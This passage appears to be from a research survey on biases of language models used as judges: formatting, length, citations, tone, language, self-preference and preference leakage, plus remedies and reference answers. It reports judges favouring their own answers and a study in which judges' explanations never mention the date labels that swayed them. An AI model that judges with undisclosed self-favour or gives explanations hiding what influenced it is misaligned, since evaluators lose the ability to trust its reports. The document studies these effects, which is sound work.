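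Formatting had a larger effect than length in four of Soumik's five judges, including judges that are neutral on length. When the judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings, bullets and bold type, their preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges with a strong preference. Two people are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the gap of at least 16 points suggests that these judges give formatting more weight than readers do.

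### Citations, majorities and tone

The fake textbook is an example of authority bias. Of CALM's six judges, ChatGPT changed its verdicts most often in response to such citations, 24.4 points above its baseline, and GPT-4-Turbo changed its verdicts least often, 1.0 point above. Invented books and quotations had more influence than invented web addresses. The strongest judges on JudgeBiasBench were also fairly resistant to citations, but Prometheus 7B changed 62.5% of its correct verdicts because of them.

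Ye and colleagues tested whether judges follow a majority by telling them, for example, that 90% of people believed one answer was better. Claude 3.5 was the steadiest of the six judges on most other edits but the most affected by this one, with 30.5 points of extra changes. The size of the claimed majority made little difference. This effect may not all be bias, because a real majority of readers would be some evidence about which answer people prefer. In JudgeBiasBench, the claim always supports the worse answer, so following it is a mistake. In ordinary testing, the judge's prompt would contain no such claim unless someone was trying to manipulate the result. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* finds no majority effect in the language models of 2026.

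In CALM, emotional tone changed more verdicts than any other feature for five of the six judges. The edits made answers cheerful, frustrated or fearful, and the judges generally judged the emotional version less favorably. Fear had the largest effect and cheerfulness the smallest. JudgeBiasBench puts the emotional language in the worse answer. This changed few of the four strong judges' correct verdicts, as expected if emotional language counts against an answer.

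These edits may actually make an answer worse. One of CALM's examples compares two decimals and adds that "it ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality". A reader who wanted help with arithmetic could reasonably mark that down. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that, for tone, the particular item explains 90% of the variation in language-model judges' changed verdicts. Some rewrites change nearly every judge's verdict and others change almost none, so much of the effect depends on the wording of particular edits. Some of the rewrites that change the most verdicts may do so because they made the answer worse.

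Judges' explanations do not reliably show what influenced their choices. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one answer as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. Across 100 pairs of creative texts, the swap changed the rate at which GPT-4o chose the first text by 16 percentage points, and Claude 3 Haiku's rate by 71. Neither judge mentioned the dates in any of its explanations.

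### Score labels, rubrics and language

The layout of the prompt can matter even when a judge grades one answer at a time and there is no second answer to swap. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept the answers fixed and changed the scoring instructions. They listed the rubric from 5 down to 1 or in random order, and replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. They measured how well each judge's grades correlated with grades from people or from GPT-4.1.

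The effects on GPT-4o were small and often helpful. On FLASK, a set of 2,001 answers with human grades, listing the highest score first raised GPT-4o's correlation with the human grades from 0.553 to 0.575, and using letter grades raised it to 0.556. The small model Qwen3 8B was less stable. On the 320 answers of Vicuna Bench, its correlation with GPT-4.1 fell from 0.664 to 0.550 with the highest score listed first, 0.514 with the scores in random order and 0.581 with letter grades.

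Sample answers in the prompt had a stronger influence. When Li, Dou and colleagues included a sample marked with a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give the answer under test a score close to the sample's. For Qwen3 8B, the correlation with the comparison grades changed by nearly 0.2. A sample with full marks didn't pull scores towards its own and gave the best accuracy. A tester who pays for a reference answer should therefore supply one that merits full marks.

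A change that lowers every model's grade equally does not affect the ranking. A change can mislead testers if they compare grades from two prompts, or if it affects some kinds of answer more than others.

Language also shifts grades. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, collected questions and answers in 23 languages, with professional translations that kept the meaning the same. Four prompted judges gave average grades that differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest grades, and Italian, French and Spanish some of the lowest. The range was 0.55 to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.71 to 1.28 for Qwen3 32B. The rubric was in the same language as the answer, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole prompt's language, not just the answer's.

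Pairwise tests miss this bias because it shifts the scores of both answers in a pair together, but it appears once someone sets a pass mark. One reward model, a judge trained to return a numerical score, ranked pairs of safety answers correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With one pass mark for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Zhou, Resck and colleagues suspected that models grade more generously when a language is less familiar to them. Their measures of model uncertainty rose with the grades, but language still affected the grades after they allowed for uncertainty.

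### Automatic searches and faulty edits

The experiments so far began with a list of suspected biases. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for new ones. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to include a known bias. If the judge chooses the rewritten answer, it has to explain its mistake at length. The teacher identifies any new bias in the explanation and adds it to another set of answers, JudgeBench. The system keeps the new bias if the judge's error rate goes up.

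The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges, including preferences for novelty and for answers that copy the source word for word. On average, the planted biases raised the error rate on JudgeBench by 6.9 points. That figure is probably too high, because the system keeps every bias that raises errors at all and measures the average effect on the same questions it used to choose the biases. Chance increases in error therefore inflate the average.

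Lai and colleagues also checked whether extra length explained their results, using a different set of questions. The planted biases raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4% and Mistral 7B's from 34.7% to 54.7%. When the researchers cut the edited answers back to about their original length, the rates fell to 27.9% and 36.1%. The cuts removed about nine-tenths of the effect, which suggests that length was the main cause, although Lai and colleagues take the remaining increase as proof that it was not. The cuts may also have removed some of the planted material, so we can't tell from this test how much of the effect was due to length alone.

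Some edits fail because they turn a bad answer into a good one. Lai and colleagues found that the two answers in a pair were equivalent in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the edited ones. Faulty edits were more common in their harder benchmark, for which they generated 6,200 edited pairs and kept the 1,341 that the judge Qwen3 32B got wrong in both orders. Human reviewers then removed 163 of these (12%) because the two answers had the same outcome. The filter on Humanity's Last Exam let faulty items through in the same way.

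On the remaining 1,178 pairs, GPT-4o made errors 74.7% of the time. Lai and colleagues had selected these pairs because another judge got them wrong, so this rate does not mean that GPT-4o is usually wrong.

### Remedies tried in the same experiments

Soumik tested several remedies by measuring how often the judge agreed with a human preference on 400 MT-Bench pairs, and how accurate it was on about 200 LLMBar pairs, each with one clearly better answer. "Swap" means judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict. "Reasoning" means asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict. "Combined" adds a five-part rubric to the reasoning prompt and also swaps the order.

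| Judge | MT-Bench: plain / swap / reasoning / combined (%) | LLMBar: plain / swap / reasoning / combined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 66.7 / 66.2 / 65.5 | 83.5 / 76.0 / 83.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 58.8 / 65.2 / 69.5 | 74.0 / 70.0 / 87.0 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 66.5 / 65.4 / 65.7 | 73.4 / 62.3 / 76.4 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 68.0 / 66.0 / 69.5 | 66.5 / 60.0 / 70.5 / 53.5 |
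| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 68.2 / 65.5 / 71.0 | 80.0 / 78.5 / 83.0 / 81.0 |

Swapping the order of the answers helped a little on MT-Bench and hurt every judge on LLMBar. The loss comes from the tie rule, because a tie is always wrong on LLMBar but can be correct on MT-Bench, where people sometimes call two answers equal. Averaging the results from the two orders, as in the worked example, avoids forcing ties.

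Asking for reasoning was the safest remedy, since it did not lower any judge's score on either set. It also reduced the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it may not reduce every bias, since *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that judging without written reasoning led to fewer extreme position effects in pairwise tests.

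A judge can agree more with people without becoming less biased. The combined method raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, the largest gain in the experiment, but Claude's preference for markdown also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. No method reduced length bias in every judge.

Training can change a judge more than prompting does. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on pairs in which the worse answer carried one of the biasing features. The model lost 10.8% of its correct verdicts on JudgeBiasBench after this bias-aware training, compared with 20.7% after ordinary training. Its scores on other tests of judging fell slightly, including from 53.4% to 49.7% on JudgeBench. In judges that output only a score, the same approach cut the loss of correct verdicts from 33.3% to 12.2% for a Qwen model and from 31.2% to 9.3% for a Llama model.

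These results may overstate the improvement. After bias-aware training, the Qwen judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the edited ones, though the edits should make no difference to an unbiased judge. The judge had probably learned to associate a citation or a confident tone with a worse answer, because its training pairs always had the planted feature in the worse answer. JudgeBiasBench cannot detect this mistake because it also puts such features in the worse answer. A fairer test would also add them to the better answer and check whether the judge still preferred it.

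Lai and colleagues had a more modest result with their own training data, which contained planted biases. The error rate on RewardBench, a general test of judges, fell from 14.3% to 13.3% for Mistral 7B and from 21.5% to 20.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Training on the same data without the planted biases made both models worse.

### From changed verdicts to errors in a ranking

A judge whose scores barely respond to anything can pass all these tests. If it gave every answer seven out of ten, no edit would change its score. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, addressed this by also making changes that should affect the score. They tested judges on answers to questions about pictures. GPT-5.1's scores stayed steady after irrelevant changes, such as a slight alteration to the picture. But when the researchers replaced the picture with a black image, GPT-5.1 often still approved answers it had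 no means of checking. Its scores fell on average by only 19% of the possible drop, compared with 91% for Gemini 3 Pro.

An irrelevant feature changes a ranking only if some models use it more than others, so the size of an effect in these experiments is not the size of the error in a ranking. Suppose a citation raises an answer's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If model A cites sources in 30% of its answers and model B in 5%, A gains about 2.5 percentage points of win rate (0.10 × 0.25). If both cite sources in 30% of their answers, the advantages roughly cancel out, and even a strong bias doesn't show in the ranking.

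Between equal models, a gain of 2.5 points corresponds to about 17 points on the chess scale, more than the gap between first and third place in Arena's November ranking. Calculating the real error would require the actual rates of citation, which edited answers do not provide, and the effect of a citation on ordinary pairs, which varies with the material. Ye and colleagues found larger effects on pairs whose answers were close in quality, and *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports larger effects on difficult coding problems judged by a small Qwen model. An effect measured on one set of questions may therefore be too large or too small for another.

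## Experiments on whether judges favour their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers beyond what their quality warrants. It is harder to measure than a bias toward length or position, because an experimenter can pad an answer or move it to the other position but cannot change who wrote it without changing the text. If a judge picks its own answer over another model's in 70% of comparisons, it may be biased, or it may have written the better answer 70% of the time.

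### Early evidence

The best-known early experiment did not settle that question. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, which also included human-written summaries. Each model compared its own summary with another and chose the better one. In a separate prompt, it had to identify which one it had written. All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over the human ones, and GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time.

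Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and after 500 examples both did so more than 90% of the time. Versions that recognised their own work better also preferred it more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear. The researchers suspected that recognition causes the preference, but accepted that a correlation could not prove it.

Nobody had established which summaries were better, but the judges can still be compared with each other. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 applied the same standard, the probability that GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's and the probability that GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's would add up to 1, since one model's win is the other's loss. For every pair of judges the sum was above 1, so each judge favoured its own summaries more than the other judge favoured them. The sum does not show which judge was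 wrong. A model could also produce this result without recognising its own writing, if it writes the kind of summary it rates highly.

### Earned and unearned preference

On questions with an answer key, a tester can check whether a judge was right to prefer its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on mathematics (MATH500), general knowledge (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals. To distinguish justified from unjustified preference, the researchers used the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right.

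When the strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. Qwen2.5 72B's answer was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own on one of these mathematics questions. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because a strong model is seldom wrong when its rival is right. Suppose that on 100 questions where only one of the two answers is right, the model's answer is right on 95. If it chooses itself on all 95 and on 86% of the other five, about 96% of its votes for itself are correct.

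In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to tasks without an answer key. Their DBG score is the difference between the scores a judge gives its own answers and the scores those answers get from "gold" judgements, which stand in for true quality. The gold judgements are majority votes by three models unrelated to those being tested: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. If those three models favour the same kind of answer, the DBG score counts that preference as quality.

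Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the bias into two parts:

$$\text{Bias} = (1-\text{Acc})\cdot\text{ILSP} - \text{Acc}\cdot(1-\text{LSP})$$

Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better according to the gold label. LSP (legitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer in those comparisons. ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the same probability in the comparisons where its own answer is worse. The first term measures how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and the second measures how often it fails to vote for its own answer when that answer is better.

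Suppose Acc is 0.6, ILSP is 0.5 and LSP is 0.8. The unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The bias is 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08, which is the difference between how often the judge votes for itself (68%) and how often it deserves to win (60%).

The total can mislead in two ways. If LSP fell to 0.67, the two terms would cancel and the bias would be about zero, although the judge would still choose its own answer in half the cases where it was worse. A judge that chooses at random can also appear biased. Its ILSP and LSP are both 0.5, so the formula reduces to 0.5 − Acc. If its own answers are better only 30% of the time, the formula gives a bias of 0.20.

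### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

ILSP is also hard to interpret. A rate of 50% could indicate strong self-preference, but a judge that cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one and picks at random would score the same. A model may well be unable to tell them apart on a question it has just answered wrongly.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore measured how often a judge would choose any wrong answer to the same question. They removed the judge's wrong answer, put in another model's wrong answer, and kept the right answer opposite it. The judge then had no answer of its own to favour. For each question they calculated

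$$\text{surplus} = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer, averaged over both orders. If several other models had also failed the question, they averaged over all of them. On open-ended tasks, they used answers that the gold label ranked below the opponent's.

They reran four earlier experiments in this way, including those of Panickssery and of both Chen teams, with 16 models and nine datasets. The table gives some of the results. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended instructions, and XSUM is one of the two news collections. The control column is the measured rate minus the surplus.

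| Judge and test | Votes for own worse answer (%) | Control: votes for another model's worse answer (%) | Surplus (points) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, MATH500 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 873 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 39.1 | 32.3 | 6.8 | 2,038 |
| Gemma 2 27B, MATH500 | 42.7 | 41.3 | 1.4 | 99 |
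| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 | 50 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 | 104 |

Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The results of about half of the experiments were no longer statistically significant. On MATH500, seven of the 11 judges chose other models' wrong answers slightly more often than their own.

The 10.4% is an average in which negative results offset positive ones, so a particular judge can exceed it. On MMLU, seven of the 11 judges still showed a significant surplus. For the Qwen2.5 models, the surplus grew steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. The control showed that small models that had seemed biased were mostly judging badly, while several large ones did favour their own mistakes.

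Some of the negative results may come from the control. The summaries that replaced GPT-4's came from newer models (Llama 3.1 405B, Hermes 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3). The gold judge, GPT-5, had ranked these summaries below the opponent's, but they may have lost by a much smaller margin than GPT-4's did. In that case, GPT-4 would have had good reason to prefer them to its own. This matters less for mathematics, where a final answer is either right or wrong.

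A judge might also choose its own wrong answer because it still believes it. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only replacements with the same wrong final answer as the judge's. Averaged over the three tests with answer keys, the surplus fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5 72B, barely changed for Qwen2.5 32B (11.6 to 11.8) and rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. Since both answers reached the same conclusion, something else in the judges' own answers, such as the reasoning or the wording, must have drawn the extra votes.

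The judges are old by current standards, and the newest, Llama 4 Scout, is from 2025. The 20.0 points for Qwen2.5 72B on MATH500 come from only 20 cases, because a strong model makes few mistakes. On AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness, the labels come from the three gold models, whose pairwise agreement (kappa) was between 0.60 and 0.68, so a fair number of the answers labelled worse on those tasks may not have been worse.

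### Answers of equal quality

Another approach is to use answers of equal quality, where an unbiased judge has no reason to choose its own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 20 models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones in both orders. The researchers recorded a self-preference only if the model chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they measured how often the judge chose one designated answer both times when neither was its own, and they subtracted this from the self-preference rate.

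Of the 20 models tested, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured others' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Seven of the 20 failed a basic check that required them to pick the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time, so their bias scores mean little. Among the 13 that passed, six favoured themselves, four favoured others, and three were close to neutral.

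Subtracting the baseline corrects only for position effects, although Yang and colleagues argue that it removes a judge's general taste in style. Either of two rival answers may be the designated one, so on average the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same answer in both orders. A judge that likes bullet points and also writes in them would still get a positive score.

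The paired answers may also differ in quality. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they graded the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point limit. Three people who grouped answers by quality agreed with the automatic sorting on 79.8% of a set of pairs that the researchers had chosen to be difficult. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be biased against its own style, or it may detect faults in its answers that GPT-5 and Gemini missed.

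### Self-preference under a rubric

Taste should matter less when the judge only has to decide whether an answer meets a written criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 judges. When an answer failed a criterion, they recorded how often the judge wrongly marked it as met. They then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

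On IFEval, a set of simple instructions such as avoiding commas, nearly all the ratios were slightly above 1, but only two judges had ratios significantly above 1. On LiveCodeBench, where each criterion was a test that a program should pass, most judges had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. However, GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, and a ratio can be large even when errors are rare. For example, an increase in errors from 0.1% to 2% would give a ratio of 20.

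GPT-5's failed programs might also contain subtler faults than those of weaker models. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping programs according to how often all 12 judges graded them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups, but the ratio for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has more subjective criteria. The reference verdict was a majority vote of five models. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Two Llama 4 judges were harsher on their own failures than on other models'. GPT-5 led the next model by about eight points on the reference scores, so its bonus did not decide first place, but a bonus of that size could change the order of models with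 closer scores.

In one check, similar to the Roytburg control but with newer models, Pombal and colleagues used only the HealthBench criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own answer 1.46 times as often as Claude's, compared with 1.52 times when the criteria were not matched. Matching removed little of the effect, unlike in most of the Roytburg experiments. A vote of models, rather than a doctor, determined which criteria had been failed, so part of the remaining gap could be disagreement about what counts as a failure rather than bias.

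### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

The closest an experimenter can come to changing an answer's author is to change who the judge is told wrote it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, did this with material that has no writing style. Each of ten models made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same ten models then graded all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

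Without labels, Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 4.88 on average and other models' 3.79. This gap alone does not show self-preference, because nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. They also excluded two judges whose grades varied little, with at least 81% of them on two neighbouring scores for each quality they graded. The average advantage for a judge's own selections was then 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, but the average was not significant in a statistical model that let the effect differ between judges. The effect varied widely, so some judges may still favour their own selections even if the average is zero.

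The researchers then took selections that a judge had graded about equally and labelled each one either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own were graded 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. Six of the ten judges both raised grades for selections labelled as their own and lowered grades for those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised grades, by 0.28 points, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them, by 0.34 points.

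A similar test on 90 research proposals found a smaller label effect. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall grade by 0.20 but lowered the grade for feasibility by 0.12. Most benchmarks hide the author's name, so this bias mainly matters when a model is told it is reviewing its own draft, or when a model names itself in its answer, as Grok occasionally did in GDPval.

### Students and relatives of the judge

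A judge can also favour answers from a model trained on the judge's own output. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on a larger model's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether the larger model then favours its student. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and used each set of answers to train one copy each of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. The three large models then judged the students' answers against each other.

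For large models i and j, let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of i, and let A(i) be the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i)-A(i)}{A(i)} + \frac{W(j,j)-A(j)}{A(j)}\right)$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%.

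| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students (%) | Qwen2.5 14B students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1 | 1.7 |

If the bias is the same on both sides, a score of 27.9% means that each judge gives its own student about 64% of the wins. The score does not show whether one judge causes most of the disagreement. A score near zero means only that the two judges agree, which could happen because GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences. The experiment also had no gold labels, so it shows that judges disagree in favour of their own students but not which student was better.

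The leakage grew with the share of generated answers in the training data and with how closely the teacher and judge were related. It was worst in the smallest students. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that small models pick up mainly surface features such as format. A tester usually can't check for this problem, because few developers disclose their training data. A similar concern arises when one model both writes a benchmark's questions and grades the answers.

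Evidence on whether judges favour models from the same developer is less consistent. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed failed answers from gpt-oss-120B 12 times as often as failed answers from unrelated models. On HealthBench the ratio was 1.4, yet GPT-5 still gave gpt-oss-120B a total score 1.5 points lower than its general strictness would predict. When Roytburg and colleagues removed answers by models related to the judge from their controls, the results hardly changed. The surplus should have risen if the older judges in that study had strongly favoured related models' wrong answers.

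### Recognition, familiarity and uncertainty

Researchers have proposed that judges favour their own answers because they recognise them, because the style is familiar, or because they are uncertain and choose badly.

The evidence that judges favour their own answers because they recognise them is mostly correlational. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own answers that they claimed and 0.72 for those they did not. But a judge may claim an answer because it looks good, which would produce the same split. Panickssery and colleagues also trained versions of their models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels or always answering "1". These versions fell on the same straight line relating self-recognition to self-preference as those trained to recognise their own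 work. Panickssery and colleagues took this as a sign that training had not distorted the result, but it also fits the simpler explanation that training changes how firmly a model chooses between any two texts, which moves both measures together.

Chae and colleagues' experiment gives stronger causal evidence because they changed only the labels. It shows that giving a judge information about authorship affects its grade. It does not show that judges identify the author unaided in ordinary use, and they gave no sign of doing so in the blind condition. The selections did contain clues to their authorship, since a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

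The familiarity explanation does not require a judge to recognise its own writing. Chae and colleagues discuss a proposal by Wataoka and colleagues that judges favour text with low perplexity, which is text they find easy to predict. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. Preference leakage fits this account well, because a student model copies its teacher's style and the judges found their students' work hard to detect. But perplexity alone does not seem to explain self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues compared only the most predictable answers, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, though only 1.03 on HealthBench.

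Uncertainty is the best-supported explanation for high measured rates on hard questions. Roytburg and colleagues calculated the entropy of each judge's votes, which is highest when the judge is split evenly between two answers. Judges that were unsure about their own wrong answers were about equally unsure about other models' wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.85. But uncertainty cannot explain the surplus that remained in the larger judges, because the control answers were to the same questions. Familiar style is the likelier cause of that surplus, but nobody has tested this directly by rewriting those wrong answers in another model's style and repeating the control.

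### Remedies for self-preference

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict is the easiest remedy, but the evidence for it has weakened. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning, and that models trained for long reasoning chose them least often. With the Roytburg control, the results were mixed. Reasoning cut the surplus of Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but the surplus of Qwen2.5 14B on MATH500 rose from −2.8 to 18.4. The two MATH500 figures come from different numbers of cases, 28 and 122, so some of that increase may be chance.

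More reasoning can make a judge both more accurate and more biased towards its own answers. When Pombal and colleagues changed the reasoning setting of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its default to low, medium or high, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to about 92%, and its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. The ratio rises when reasoning removes more of the judge's errors on other models' answers than on its own.

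Changing the format of the verdict has worked somewhat better. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges checked criteria than when they compared two answers directly, and even less after the researchers dropped criteria on which the judges often disagreed. Yang and colleagues kept the pairwise format but had the judge choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then used the majority as the verdict. This reduced the bias of four self-favouring judges by 31.5% on average. Most of the reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, while that of the other three fell by less than a fifth on average.

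A tester can avoid direct self-preference by never letting a model grade its own answers, and can avoid the label effect by removing names and self-references. A judge may still favour models trained on its outputs or models from the same family. Preventing this requires a judge with no connection to any model in the comparison, which is hard to verify while training data stay secret. A panel of judges from different developers reduces self-preference but does not eliminate it.

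## Experiments that give a judge the correct answer or withhold it

If a judge makes mistakes because it lacks the correct answer, supplying that answer should prevent them. An experimenter can test this by having one judge grade the same answers with no reference answer, with one written by a model, and with one written by a person, keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

### What expert references add

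Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, ran this experiment on questions with clear correct answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, which took about an hour each. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for 2023. The payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000 total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the nine months from April cost $7,875. The company has paid only $3,000 by the end of 2023, so it must record the other $4,875 as owed. A model can explain the accounting rule fluently and still calculate this amount incorrectly.

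The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each answer correct, incorrect or unsure, treating an answer with any error as incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges, and each judge's verdict was the majority result of five runs.

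Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which judge and experts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. As before, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The table covers the pairwise task, in which the judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. It separates questions the judge had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong.

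| Judge | Questions it answered correctly: no reference / its own / human | Questions it got wrong: no reference / its own / human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.16 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 / 0.88 / 0.91 | −0.08 / −0.08 / 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.21 / 0.14 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.02 / 0.56 |

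Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it had answered incorrectly itself. A human reference restored most of the agreement, so missing knowledge must have caused most of the loss, though these questions may also be harder to grade. The results were similar when judges graded one answer at a time. On the questions they had got wrong, kappa was between 0.03 and 0.18 without a reference and between 0.56 and 0.81 with a human one.

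These figures may make the human references look slightly better than they are. The annotators saw the same references when they marked the answers, so a mistake in a reference could lead the judge and an annotator to the same wrong verdict, which would count as agreement.

A reference can also reduce the effect of style. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested Kev-4B, a small model built for making decisions, on pairs of answers that differed in elaborateness. When the worse answer was more elaborate, Kev-4B's accuracy fell by 26.0 points if it compared the two directly and by 12.2 points if it graded them separately, but did not fall if it had a reference.

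### Overrating wrong answers

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages. They first checked what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt included a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding one changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. On a subset of the answers, the changes were compared with human labels and generally agreed with them. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists a specially trained judge with a kappa of 0.69 to 0.75 with references and 0.63 to 0.68 without them.

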